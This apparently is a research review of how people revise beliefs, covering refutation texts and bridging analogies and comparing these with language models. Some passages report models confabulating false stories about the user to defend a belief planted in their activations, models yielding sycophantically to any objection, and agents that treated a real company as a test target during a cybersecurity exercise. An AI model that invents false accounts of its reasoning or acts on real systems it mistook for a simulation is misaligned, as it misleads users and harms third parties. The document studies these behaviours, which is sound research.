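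Some students read a stronger version of the finding, in which scientists all over the world had reached the same result by two independent methods. Students believed the two versions about equally, with average ratings of 5.4 and 5.6. Of the sixteen students who rejected the stronger version, seven attacked one line of evidence and ignored the other. Someone with good evidence for a theory should be somewhat suspicious of a finding against it, but that does not justify ignoring half the evidence for the finding. The comparison between the two camps is weaker evidence of bias, because the students chose their own theories and may have differed in other ways.

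Belief in the meteor theory tended to fall further among students who both believed the finding and saw that it conflicted with the theory. Neither the rating of belief in the finding nor the rating of conflict reliably predicted the drop on its own, but the product of the two did, with a correlation of 0.46.

### What makes a change of theory more likely

Chinn and Brewer think people rarely give up a theory until they have another that supplies a plausible mechanism. The students who thought a light bulb uses up current kept that belief despite a large amount of evidence against it. They worried that if the same current returned to the battery, nothing could explain why batteries run down. They changed their minds only after the teacher used an analogy to show how a battery can lose energy while the current stays constant.

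The experiment with 64 students did not support this. Belief in the meteor theory fell by 0.97 points among students who had read about volcanoes and by 0.72 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chinn and Brewer suggest that most undergraduates feel no pressing need for a theory of extinctions, so they can doubt one without having another. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

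People are also more likely to change their minds when the evidence is unambiguous. In one experiment that Chinn and Brewer review, people tried to discover a hidden rule. 91% of those who got unambiguous evidence against their hypothesis moved to a correct or partly correct one, whereas most who got ambiguous evidence kept their wrong hypothesis. In another experiment, students who watched clear acetone turn into an invisible gas resisted the idea that its weight stayed the same. They accepted this much more readily for iodine, whose gas is coloured, and many then accepted it for acetone as well.

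A series of results can also rule out students' excuses one by one. Some fourth-graders believed that sweaters produce heat, so they left thermometers inside sweaters for 15 minutes. When the temperature did not rise, they decided they had not waited long enough. They left the thermometers overnight, then blamed cold draughts and sealed the sweaters in plastic bags. The teacher did not suggest that the heat comes from the body until several days later, when the children had run out of explanations. At least some of them then changed their theory.

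Learners find evidence most credible when they already believe it. For example, some students said that a cell's membrane lets in only what the cell needs. When an interviewer reminded them that cells can be poisoned, which they knew but had never connected with membranes, they revised their theory.

Knowledge can also help people resist contrary evidence. Chinn and Brewer (2001), in *Models of data*, propose that people judge data by picturing how the data came about and looking for other possible causes. People who know more can find more of these alternatives. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, people became less sure of their view on whether capital punishment deters crime after reading a study that contradicted it, but after they read a critique of the study's methods, they were more convinced than they had been at the start.

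Finally, people are more likely to change their minds if they think hard about the evidence, which they tend to do when the issue affects them or they expect to have to justify their opinion. Still, contrary evidence does not reliably change people's minds. Masnick, Klahr and Knowles cite a few later studies in which it changed children's beliefs, but many others in which contradiction alone was not enough to change the beliefs of children or adults.

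### Simulated students that accept any correction

Teachers and AI tutors can practise on language models that play students. This is useful only if the simulated student responds differently to good and bad teaching. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving*, tested seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion weights. They told each model to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer to a maths problem, then gave it one of three kinds of feedback.

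Suppose the student has added 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the tops and bottoms of the fractions separately. Targeted feedback addresses the mistake by telling the student to find a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a mistake the student did not make, perhaps by advising the student to think about multiplication. Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. If F<sub>T</sub>, F<sub>M</sub> and F<sub>G</sub> are the shares of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after each kind, the selective flip score is:

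$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A student who changed only for the right reason would score 1. Llama-3.1-8B switched in 73%, 68% and 59% of cases on one set of problems, for a score of 0.09. GPT-OSS-120B switched in 96%, 94% and 93%, for a score of 0.02. No model scored above 0.14 on either of two problem sets, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback was relevant. Several models could write a coherent account of the student's mistaken reasoning beforehand, but they abandoned that reasoning as soon as the teacher objected.

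Do and colleagues call this sycophancy, but the term is only loosely accurate. They objected only to wrong answers, and they counted a switch only if the new answer was correct. They had not told the models which misconception caused the wrong answer. A model that can add fractions had no misconception to give up, so it worked out the sum again. In line with this, the models that corrected themselves most often after generic feedback had the lowest scores. The experiment shows that these models are bad at staying in character. To find out whether they give way to any objection, a researcher would also have to object to correct answers.

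Do and colleagues fine-tuned two of the smaller models on example responses in which the student accepts targeted feedback and resists other kinds. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on one set of problems and 0.250 on the other, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 0.447 and 0.090. Reinforcement learning that rewarded switching after targeted feedback, and penalised it otherwise, usually raised the scores further. Developers can therefore train a model to respond selectively to feedback, whether or not it has an underlying misconception.

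### A planted belief that survives correction

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, showed the opposite behaviour in Ou's *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026). Ou recorded a model's activations as it was about to write a haiku on one topic, such as quarks. Ou then added part of that pattern to the model's activations while it processed a request for a haiku about a cellphone, without changing the text of the request.

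When asked to quote the request, six open models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 model-topic combinations. The four models whose poems Ou could score reliably wrote about the injected topic in 95 of 96 poems.

Ou then added one of three warnings to the prompt: a vague hint that something was off, an instruction to reread the request, or a statement of the real topic. With each warning, the models wrote about the real topic alone in only 3% or 4% of poems and covered both topics in another 5% to 13%.

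Models often acknowledged the conflict in their written reasoning and then explained it away. One model, asked for a haiku about a quark while "antibiotic" was injected, reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected themselves, although the user had never mentioned antibiotics. In the model that Ou examined most closely, such stories about the user appeared in 8% of responses to the vague warning and 46% of responses to the warning that named the real topic. Across all the warnings, 71% of the reasoning asserted the injected topic without such a story.

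Ou tested whether the injection had garbled the warning itself by confining the injection to a later part of the prompt. The model still misquoted the untouched request in seven of eight cases. But the comparison with stubborn students is loose. Students keep a theory because it has explained things before, whereas these models had no evidence for the injected topic. Ou pushed their activations toward it directly, at a chosen strength, and the same warning might have overcome a weaker push. The false belief was also about the current request rather than how the world works.

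A real incident comes closer to showing what a model does when evidence contradicts its working theory. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Hu, He and colleagues report in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) that one agent mistook a real company for part of the exercise. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

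### Accepting too little evidence

Models can also treat weak evidence as decisive. For *MuSeToM*, Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,415 test cases in which a character believes something and then comes across a clue. The model has to say whether the clue is enough to change the character's mind. Noor, for example, thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. If the foam tastes of almonds, she has good reason to change her mind, but a carton of almond milk nearby is not enough.

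The best of 18 models judged 86% of the cases correctly, compared with 94% for three graduate students. When asked what the character should now believe, the best model got 75% right and the students 94%. Many errors came from treating a striking clue as sufficient evidence. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and judging what a character should believe may require different abilities from revising one's own answer.

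Hu and colleagues arranged truthful social media posts so that they suggested a rumour without establishing it. In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of 14 models accepted more than 65% of such rumours. Because the models held no earlier belief that the posts contradicted, the experiment measures how readily they accept unsupported claims rather than whether they revise existing beliefs.

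### Where the human categories fit

Some of these responses fit Chinn and Brewer's categories, at least on the surface. When Ou gave no warning, the models' reasoning never mentioned the real topic, which looks like ignoring. A model that attributes the warning to a user's mistake is rejecting the evidence. If it attributes the warning to the user changing their mind, it accepts the words but reinterprets them. The agent that mistook a real company for part of an exercise also reinterpreted what it found. Writing about both topics resembles a peripheral change, because the model takes the evidence into account but keeps the injected topic. None of the experiments produced a clear case of exclusion or abeyance.

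The simulated students don't fit Chinn and Brewer's categories well. Switching to the right answer resembles theory change, but "that's not correct, try again" contains no data to accept or explain. Chinn and Brewer left out the combination of changing a theory without explaining the data because they thought it psychologically implausible, but a model does this when it changes its answer after an objection that offers no evidence.

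Another problem is that Chinn and Brewer classified people largely by the reasons they gave, and a model's stated reason is weak evidence of which category it belongs in. In Ou's experiment, the injection caused the wrong answer, and the model's story about a confused user had nothing to do with it. People also invent reasons for their choices, so the difference between them and models is one of degree.

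### Changing an answer without changing a concept

A conversation does not alter a model's weights. The program runs the model on the text so far, adds a word and repeats. An objection can change the answer because it becomes part of that text. In a new conversation without the objection, the same weights produce the same probabilities as before. Some chatbots save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts, but this doesn't alter the weights either. The weights change only if developers train the model further, as Do and colleagues did with their simulated students.

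A model could still revise a concept for the rest of a conversation. For example, an explanation of why heat is not a substance might change its answers to many questions about heat. To test for this, a researcher would have to ask questions besides the one the model was challenged on, because a model can change a single answer just because someone objected, whatever the objection said.

When a language model simulates a student, a corrected answer can be weak evidence that the model received targeted feedback. GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself in 96% of cases after targeted feedback and in 93% after being told only that it was wrong. A correction therefore multiplies the odds that the feedback was targeted by only 0.96/0.93, or about 1.03. For Llama-3.1-8B, the factor is 0.73/0.59, or about 1.24.

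A better test would include bad objections to correct answers as well as good objections to wrong ones. A model that yields to any objection will abandon correct answers too, and may abandon a correction when someone objects to it. Resisting objections does not prove that a model has a sound concept either, as Ou's models show. Researchers do, however, use debate and self-scrutiny to test beliefs they have implanted by fine-tuning.

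Even correct answers to new questions don't necessarily show that students believe what they were taught. In an earlier study by Brewer and Chinn, undergraduates read about relativity and quantum mechanics. Many understood the theories well enough to apply them to unfamiliar problems but still did not believe them. Similarly, a language model can work out what follows from a claim in its prompt, then return to its old answers once the claim is removed.

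## Trials of texts that name and refute a misconception

Students who see contrary evidence often fail to notice which of their beliefs it contradicts. A refutation text names the belief directly. *Debunking myths in medical education* (de Bruin, 2019) gives a template that begins "Some people think X. However, this is not true" and then explains the correct view in detail. Dozens of experiments have tested such texts, usually against expository texts, the kind found in textbooks, which explain the correct view without mentioning the error.

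### Two texts on the same misconception

Suppose a reader thinks that summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. A teacher could offer either of these texts:

| | Expository text | Refutation text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The earth travels round the sun once a year, and many places have warm summers and cold winters. | Many people think that summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. This is not true. |
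| Explanation | The earth is closest to the sun in early January. Its axis is tilted, so in June the northern half leans towards the sun. Sunlight then strikes that half more directly and for more hours a day, which warms it. In December it leans away. | The same explanation, word for word |

Both openings have 18 words, so a difference in what readers learn would have to come from naming and rejecting the misconception. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* (Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak, 2019) used similar pairs. The refutation version of its passage on star colours says that many people wrongly think red stars are hotter than blue ones. The expository version says only that a casual stargazer can't easily tell which are hotter.

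According to the Knowledge Revision Components account, the refutation text first reminds readers of their belief about distance and rejects it, so that they can compare it with the explanation that follows. Distance can't explain why the northern winter falls when the earth is closest to the sun, but the tilt can. The tilt also explains the long days in June, and this extra connection makes readers more likely to use it when they later answer a question about summer. Readers of the expository text may never make the comparison. They may learn that the northern half leans towards the sun in June and conclude that it is warmer because it is nearer.

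### The average effect

Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, pooled 44 comparisons from 33 studies, with 3,869 participants in all. They included only experiments in which the other text gave the same general information, and they counted tests of factual learning, not of opinions. Their measure of the effect, Hedges' g, is essentially the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation s, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

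$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{refutation}} - \text{mean}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The pooled value was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.51), an advantage of about 6 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 66% of the people who read the other text, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This is a useful gain from a sentence or two, but the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal.

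The true average may be lower, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. When Schroeder and Kucera used a standard method to fill in studies that seemed to be missing, the effect fell to 0.28, or about 4 points on the same test. Of the study features they tested, only the type of publication was significantly related to the size of the effect. The average was 0.45 in journal articles but 0.11 in dissertations, which students have to write whatever they find. Schroeder and Kucera concluded that publication bias was not a substantial concern. The low average in dissertations gives some reason to doubt this, although it comes from only six comparisons.

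A later and larger meta-analysis reached a similar average after a wider search for unpublished work. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) covered 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 when studies compared scores after reading and by 0.36 when they compared changes in scores. On the same measures, the texts reduced inaccurate beliefs by 0.38 and 0.31. Unpublished studies again had smaller effects than published ones (0.31 compared with 0.39 for scores after reading), but the difference could be due to chance.

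Danielson and colleagues examined 26 possible moderators, including the subject, the age of the readers and how well the text's sentences connected, but none explained why some studies found larger effects than others. They take this as a sign that refutation texts work fairly consistently, but their own figures make it seem more likely that the texts vary a good deal in how well they work, for reasons nobody has yet identified. They estimate that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. If effects follow a bell curve, about one in five would favour the comparison text.

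Schroeder and Kucera's results count against the idea that refutation texts work because they are longer. In the 18 comparisons where the two texts differed in length by less than 10%, the average effect was 0.45. Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about who benefits, because most participants were college students and 37 of Schroeder and Kucera's 44 comparisons did not classify readers by how much they already knew.

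### Trials that found no advantage

Blood speeds up when it enters a narrow section of a vessel, because the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening in the same time. Many people think it slows down, as cars do when a road narrows. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* (Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that used this and similar misconceptions with 161 first-year medical students. The students answered four questions about blood flow and pressure, read a text about each question, and then answered four related ones. All the texts gave the right answer and explained it. For half of the students, the texts also stated and refuted a common misconception.

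Average scores rose from 36.3% to 58.8% with the refutations and from 34.3% to 57.1% without them. Correct information alone therefore raised scores about as much, although De Bruin argues that it won't reorganise a learner's knowledge. This may be because the wrong options in the first set of questions described common misconceptions, so students in both groups had recently considered those misconceptions when they read the right answer. The trial was also fairly small, with about 80 students in each group, so a simple comparison had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28.

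The students had also rated how sure they were of each answer. The refutation group later corrected 61.0% of the errors they had been unsure about but only 35.8% of those they had been confident about. The other group corrected 66.0% and 40.3%. Confident wrong answers are more likely to reflect real misconceptions, since an unsure one may be little more than a guess. Trials that count every wrong answer as a misconception will therefore tend to overstate how easy misconceptions are to correct.

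Yazbec and colleagues also found no clear advantage for refutation texts in a preregistered trial. Each of 157 college students read refutation texts in one session and expository texts in another, about a week apart. The texts covered ten topics, from Newton's laws to inflation, and were each 346 to 349 words long. In their statistical model, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.6 after a refutation text and about 1.4 after an expository one. The difference was in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

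These students, too, had answered questions on each topic before reading. Danielson and colleagues acknowledge that such a pretest could bring misconceptions to mind, which would help readers of either text. They cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which only some participants took a pretest. The pretest helped, but refutation texts still worked better than expository ones, so pretests probably don't account for all of the negative results.

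### A large effect against an unrelated text

Hefter (2026) reported a much larger effect in *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Students, and often their teachers, misread it as the probability that there is no real effect. Hefter tested 157 psychology students who had all taken an introductory statistics course, and 98% made at least one such mistake before the intervention.

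About half of the students read a 400-word text that explained what a p-value means, refuted the common misreadings and described alternatives. The others read about online learning. Hefter scored answers from −4, for being very sure of a wrong answer, to +4, for being very sure of a right one. Scores rose by an average of 1.12 points among students who read about p-values and by 0.06 among the rest. Among those who read about p-values, watching 87 seconds of funny videos beforehand raised the gain from 0.90 to 1.33.

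Hefter reports an effect of 2.34 standard deviations, but that figure appears to add together the gains of the students who watched the funny videos and those who watched a neutral one. The averages in the paper imply an effect of about 1.2, which is still large. Hefter compared the text with one that did not mention statistics, so the experiment shows that students learned from a good short text about p-values, but not whether refuting the misreadings helped. A plain explanation might have done as well. The students also took the final test straight after reading and scored only about 1.3 on average, so many were still wrong or unsure.

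### How long the correction lasts

Schroeder and Kucera found no sign that the advantage fades. It averaged 0.39 in studies that tested people on the same day and 0.43 in those that tested them between eight days and a month later. But these were mostly different studies with different texts, so the figures don't show that the same readers kept what they had learned. Only two comparisons included a test more than a month later.

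In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020) followed 64 student teachers in Spain over time. They first asked the students how strongly they believed nine misconceptions about education, and whether they would use teaching methods based on them. Some weeks later, each student read refutation texts about six of the misconceptions and nothing about the other three.

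Belief in the six refuted misconceptions fell immediately after reading. Thirty days later it had returned to its starting level, although it was still slightly lower than belief in the other three. The students' intention to use the methods also dipped and partly recovered, but it did not clearly dip more for the refuted misconceptions. In an earlier experiment with working teachers, beliefs also changed at first, but the effect disappeared within a month, and the teachers were as willing as before to use the discredited methods. In both experiments, some of the texts also discredited the origin of the misconception, but this made no difference.

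The student experiment compared the refutation text with reading nothing, so most of the benefit of the explanation had faded along with that of the refutation. Student teachers may have gone on hearing the misconceptions. When asked about each one at the end, they reported in about a quarter of cases that they had since received information contradicting the refutation text. On a scale where 5 means definitely true, they rated the misconception 3.03 on average in those cases, compared with 2.64 when the information had agreed with the text. This is only suggestive, since people may remember best what supports the view they already hold. Ferrero and colleagues also cite a study in which student teachers' ideas about the motion of projectiles were still better two months later. That study combined refutation texts with live demonstrations, and people may find corrections easier to trust in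 physics.

A correction can have a large effect and still leave much of the false belief in place. In *Debunking*, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) pooled misinformation experiments with 6,878 participants. Corrections had effects of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but the misinformation continued to influence people, with effects of 0.75 to 1.06. Its continued influence was stronger when people had thought of reasons to support it, which fits the idea that a belief with many connections is harder to dislodge.

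### Corrections inside a chatbot's answer

People increasingly read corrections in answers from language models, where the correction may be only a small part of the text. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave models false statements adapted from exam questions, in messages from a student asking for search terms or study resources. The study then showed some of the replies to 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each crowdworker rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply to each one.

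Some replies said plainly that the statement was wrong, some only hedged (for example, by calling it an oversimplification), some affirmed it and then hedged, and some simply affirmed it. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. Even then, English speakers marked the false statements as inaccurate in only 46.7% of their ratings and German speakers in 43.8%, compared with 28.7% and 28.6% after replies that only hedged. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed the statement and then hedged reliably corrected ratings, and it is not clear why.

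These replies were not well-made refutation texts. Model answers to such requests averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained the pushback, and participants thought their task was to judge the suggested search terms. The statements were also technical, so many participants may have been unsure about them rather than misled. Because the study used existing replies rather than four versions of one reply, the replies may have differed in other ways too. The results suggest that a clear refutation helps, but that readers can easily miss it in a long answer about something else.

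### Does repeating a falsehood strengthen it?

A writer usually has to repeat a falsehood to refute it. People tend to find familiar claims more believable, and they may remember a claim after forgetting that someone called it false. In 2012 Lewandowsky and colleagues described this risk as the familiarity backfire effect, in which a correction could leave people believing the falsehood more than before, or introduce it to people who had never heard it. They also suggested that corrections could backfire by presenting too many counterarguments or by threatening beliefs central to a person's identity.

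Ferrero and colleagues cite several studies in which corrections strengthened the beliefs they were meant to weaken, and several later studies that failed to replicate this backfire effect. Danielson and colleagues conclude that such effects are rare and small. Their meta-analysis is a reasonable test of the worry that repeating a falsehood makes it more familiar and so more widely believed, because it compares texts that repeat a falsehood with texts that mostly don't. In the ten studies that measured inaccurate beliefs directly, readers of refutation texts held fewer of them than readers of the other texts. They would have held more if repeating the falsehood did more harm than refuting it did good.

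If people forget the "false" label sooner than the claim, the harm should show up after a delay. The student teachers' beliefs did drift back within a month, but only to the starting level, and they remained slightly weaker than beliefs that no text had mentioned. This looks more like ordinary forgetting of what they had learned than a backfire.

Particular texts can still do harm that an average doesn't show, especially when effects vary as widely as these do. Researchers usually study common misconceptions, so there is also less evidence about readers who have never met the misconception. Danielson and colleagues recommend refutations where people are likely to hold a misconception, particularly a harmful one. For learners with little background knowledge, they put more emphasis on building correct knowledge.

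### What a fair test on a language model would need

The worry about familiarity applies more directly to language models, because training on a refutation text makes a model more likely to produce both the sentence that states the misconception and the one that rejects it. Researchers have tested this with training documents that label a claim as false. To learn whether refutation helps models as it sometimes helps people, they would also need to separate the effect of the refutation from the effects of whatever accompanies it.

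Researchers could train copies of the same model on different texts of equal length. One copy would get only an explanation, another would get the same explanation with a refutation, a third would get only the refutation, and a fourth would get an unrelated text. Comparing only the copy that got both the explanation and the refutation with the copy that got the unrelated text would repeat the weakness of Hefter's design. A fifth copy, trained on text that states the misconception without rejecting it, would show how much repetition alone strengthens the misconception.

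The model would already have to hold the misconception. Researchers should ask about it in several different wordings and record how much probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, since the medical students had more trouble correcting confident errors. They should also include false claims that the model already rejects, to see whether naming these does any harm. Pretests are less of a problem with models than with people, as long as the later test starts in a new conversation.

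A fair test would cover many misconceptions, assign them at random to the different kinds of text, and treat each misconception as one case in the analysis. Results with people vary so much from study to study that testing a single misconception could easily mislead, however many questions the researchers ask about it.

The final questions should go beyond the wording of the training text. Some should require the model to apply the correct view to new problems, and others should set tasks where the old belief would lead to a different action. The working teachers changed what they said they believed but not what they planned to do in class. A model might likewise state the correct view and then ignore it when writing a lesson plan.

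Durability also needs a different test, because a model's weights don't change during a month of disuse. The nearest counterpart to a month of ordinary life is further training. Researchers could compare further training on unrelated text with further training on text that occasionally repeats the misconception. If the error came back only in the second case, the new exposure probably caused it. If it came back in both, the original correction was probably fragile.

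## Bridging analogies, and training text that reaches a surprising claim by steps

A bridging analogy starts from something students already get right and extends it, one case at a time, to the case they get wrong, whereas a refutation text starts from the error.

The standard example is a book lying on a table. Physicists say the table pushes up on the book, but many students say the table is only in the way and can't push anything. Yet most students accept that a compressed spring pushes back on the hand holding it down. Stephens and Clement (2008), in *Anchoring Student Reasoning in Prior Knowledge*, report a diagnostic test on which 93% of students gave this answer and 80% were confident of it. They call such a case an anchor.

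### From a spring to a table

*Roles for Explanatory Models and Analogies in Conceptual Change* (Clement, 2013) describes a lesson that leads from the spring to the table through two intermediate cases. For about 25 minutes, the teacher asks the class questions about each case in turn.

| Case | What is new | What students should carry over to it |
|---|---|---|
| A hand presses on a spring | Nothing, since most students get this right | |
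| A book rests on a foam pad | A book replaces the hand, and foam replaces the coil | Something squashed pushes back, whatever is squashing it |
| A book rests on a thin, flexible board | The support bends instead of squashing | A solid object can be springy too |
| A book rests on a table | The bend is too small to see | The table pushes back as the board does |

Students already have the idea of springiness, but they have to learn that it applies to tables. Clement counts this as conceptual change when the range of cases a concept covers changes significantly. This idea draws heavily on diSessa's view that teachers can reuse pieces of intuitive knowledge.

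At the last step, students have to believe in a bend they can't see. The teacher can make it visible by laying a mirror flat on a desk and bouncing a beam of light off it onto a wall. When someone stands on the desk, the spot of light moves down the wall. The lessons also include a model of matter as particles joined by spring-like bonds, which explains how something as stiff as a table can push back.

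### Trials with students

Brown and Clement (1987) interviewed 21 high school students who had never studied physics, and 14 of them said that a table does not push up on a book resting on it. They split these 14 into two matched groups and asked them to think aloud as they worked through a written explanation. One group's text used a chain of bridging cases, while the other's used a more standard teaching-by-example approach. The bridging group did significantly better on the original problem and on new ones, and found its text more understandable and believable.

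Clement describes what seems to be a later report of the same experiment. The comparison text was a passage of equal length from a well-known physics textbook. It stated Newton's third law (when one object pushes on another, the second pushes back equally hard) and then gave many concrete examples. The bridging text used a few carefully chosen cases, so its advantage did not come from length or from a larger number of examples. The advantage could have come from the order of the cases, or from spending more time on situations like the book and the table. Each group had only about seven students, so the experiment provides little evidence about the size of the advantage.

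*Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions* (Clement, 1993) describes a larger trial of lessons on forces from stationary objects, friction, and Newton's third law for moving objects. Stephens and Clement report results for two of these topics. On forces from stationary objects, average scores rose from 24.7% to 79.2%, a gain of about 55 percentage points, compared with 28 in traditionally taught classes. On the third law, scores rose from 26.0% to 70.2%, a gain of 44 points, compared with 14.5.

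For the lessons on stationary objects, the difference between the two sets of classes was more than one standard deviation, well above the average of about 0.4 for refutation texts. But whole lessons with class discussion have an obvious advantage over a page of reading. The lessons also combined the bridging cases with the mirror demonstration and the particle model, and some students changed their minds after each of these. Clement inferred that each technique helped some students. The trial therefore supports the lessons as a whole but does not show how much the bridging cases contributed.

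### Why some analogies fail

Teachers sometimes misjudge what students will find obvious. Clement and colleagues expected most students to agree that a brick wall exerts a force on a fist that hits it. Only 40% agreed, and only 22% were confident. When the researchers put a spring between the person and the wall, the example became part of a successful lesson. Stephens and Clement suggest that students need to see something that could be doing the pushing.

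Students can also give the right answer for a reason that does not apply to other cases. When asked about two identical carts with a compressed spring between them, 96% of students answered correctly, but only 32% did when the spring was attached to only one cart. Many students probably answered the first question correctly by relying on the symmetry of the picture, which does not help when a moving object hits a stationary one.

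Even a student who is right about the first case for a good reason may not accept that the second is like it. Brown and Clement (1989), in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*, analysed four tutoring case studies, two in which students changed their concepts and two in which they did not. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how well the method works on average, but it does show how an analogy can fail. One student was sure that a strongman on a railway car would feel the same force in a collision whether his car or the other one was moving, but could not apply this to a collision between two identical lifeless objects. In a conference paper on how people judge analogies, Clement warns that students may not understand why two cases are alike unless they can convince themselves of it intuitively.

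Bridging cases replace one difficult comparison with several easier ones, but the student has to accept all of them, so a single unconvincing case can make the whole sequence fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40% of students would accept a direct comparison between the spring and the table, and the teacher instead uses three steps to connect them. If 90% of the students who reach each step accept it, about 73% will accept all three. If only 70% do, about 34% will, and the direct comparison would have worked better.

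Clement cites a study by Chiu and Lin in which several analogies worked better than one if they explained different aspects of a topic, but not if they resembled each other. In another study, by Harrison and Treagust, many students thought that atoms were alive and divided like cells, apparently because they had taken their teachers' analogies too literally. Clement also warns that an analogy may leave a misconception intact, so that students later go back to it. This is one reason to combine analogies with contrary evidence.

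### A trial that combined refutation and analogy

Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou (2025), in *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning*, tested analogies together with refutations on 160 trainee teachers in Greece. The topic was self-regulated learning, in which students set their own goals, choose how to study and check their own progress. Many of the trainees approved of this approach but also believed that teaching mainly means passing on information.

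The researchers randomly gave each trainee one of four texts. The basic text explained the benefits of self-regulated learning. A second also criticised traditional teaching, and a third compared the student to a tourist exploring a new place alone. The fourth did both and added that a student in a traditional classroom is like a tourist who sees only what the guide has chosen.

Trainees rated statements from 1 to 6 before reading and again immediately afterwards. The clearest change was in the belief that teaching means passing on information. Among those who read the combined text, the average score rose from 3.21 to 4.10, with higher scores meaning stronger rejection of the belief. The other three texts raised it by less than 0.65. Most of the other beliefs had little room for improvement, because the trainees already held the views the researchers favoured.

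Skopeliti and colleagues conclude that the combination worked best. However, the tests they describe compare each group's scores before and after reading, so a larger gain in one group could be due to chance unless a direct comparison between the groups rules that out. The combined text was also longer, at 1,080 words compared with 512 for the basic one. Trainees who have just read a criticism of traditional teaching can also easily guess which answers the researchers hope for. The trial gives some reason to try refutation and analogy together, but it did not test bridging, because it used a single analogy with no intermediate cases.

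### Stepping stones in a model's training text

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried something similar on language models, though for a different purpose. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on a surprising text may apply what it learned where it doesn't belong. After training on a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, a model became more likely to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. They call this priming.

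They used 1,320 short texts, ranging from true facts to scrambled words, each built around one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "electrician" or "haggis". In each experiment they mixed one text into ordinary training data for 20 to 40 consecutive training steps. They then measured how much more probable the keyword had become after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". If k is the keyword and T is one of these openings, the priming score is:

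$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over } T \text{ of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T)}$$

A score of 1 means no change on average. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 after every opening, the score is 100. To check that the model had learned the text itself, the researchers calculated the same ratio for the words that lead up to the keyword in the original text.

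The best predictor of priming was how low a probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. There was little priming when that probability was above about 1 in 1,000. The pattern held in three families of models (PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama), and in PaLM-2 it appeared after training on a text only three times. It was much weaker when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it. These results are about how far a claim spreads, and they leave open whether its prior plausibility also predicts how well training implants it.

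If a surprising keyword causes priming, making the same keyword less surprising should reduce the priming. The researchers asked another model, Gemini, to rewrite the texts so that they kept the same content but led up to the keyword with an explanation and a closely related word. One original text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The new version first says that they are bright red-orange instead of yellow, and then that "vermilion" is the more accurate word.

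Suppose the model gives "vermilion" a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the original sentence. In the new version, it might give "red-orange" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and then, after reading that, give "vermilion" 1 in 100. The product is still 1 in 100,000, so the claim is as surprising as before, but the surprise is spread over two words.

Sun and colleagues applied this method to the texts that had caused the most priming. The median reduction in priming was 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original texts. In PaLM-2, rewording the texts or describing the consequences of their claims reduced priming less. It isn't clear how many texts were tested. The paper's main text gives 48, four for each of 12 keywords, but according to an appendix, these experiments used only four of the keywords, which would make 16 texts.

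A 75% reduction can still leave a good deal of priming. If the score falls from 100 to 25, the model is still 25 times as likely as before training to call sand vermilion. Some of the reduction may be due to chance, because texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower when tested again. The smaller effect of rewording suggests that chance does not explain all of it.

More seriously, the score counts only the keyword. A model trained on the new banana text might start calling sand "red-orange" instead of "vermilion", and its priming score would still go down. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms in future work. Until someone does this, we can't rule out that the stepping stones moved some of the unwanted spread to other words rather than removing it.

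### How close is the comparison?

Both methods make a surprising conclusion less abrupt by adding steps before it. Each step in the physics lesson is a new situation that the student has to judge, whereas the steps in Sun and colleagues' texts are words that lead up to another word. The model never has to decide whether two cases are alike.

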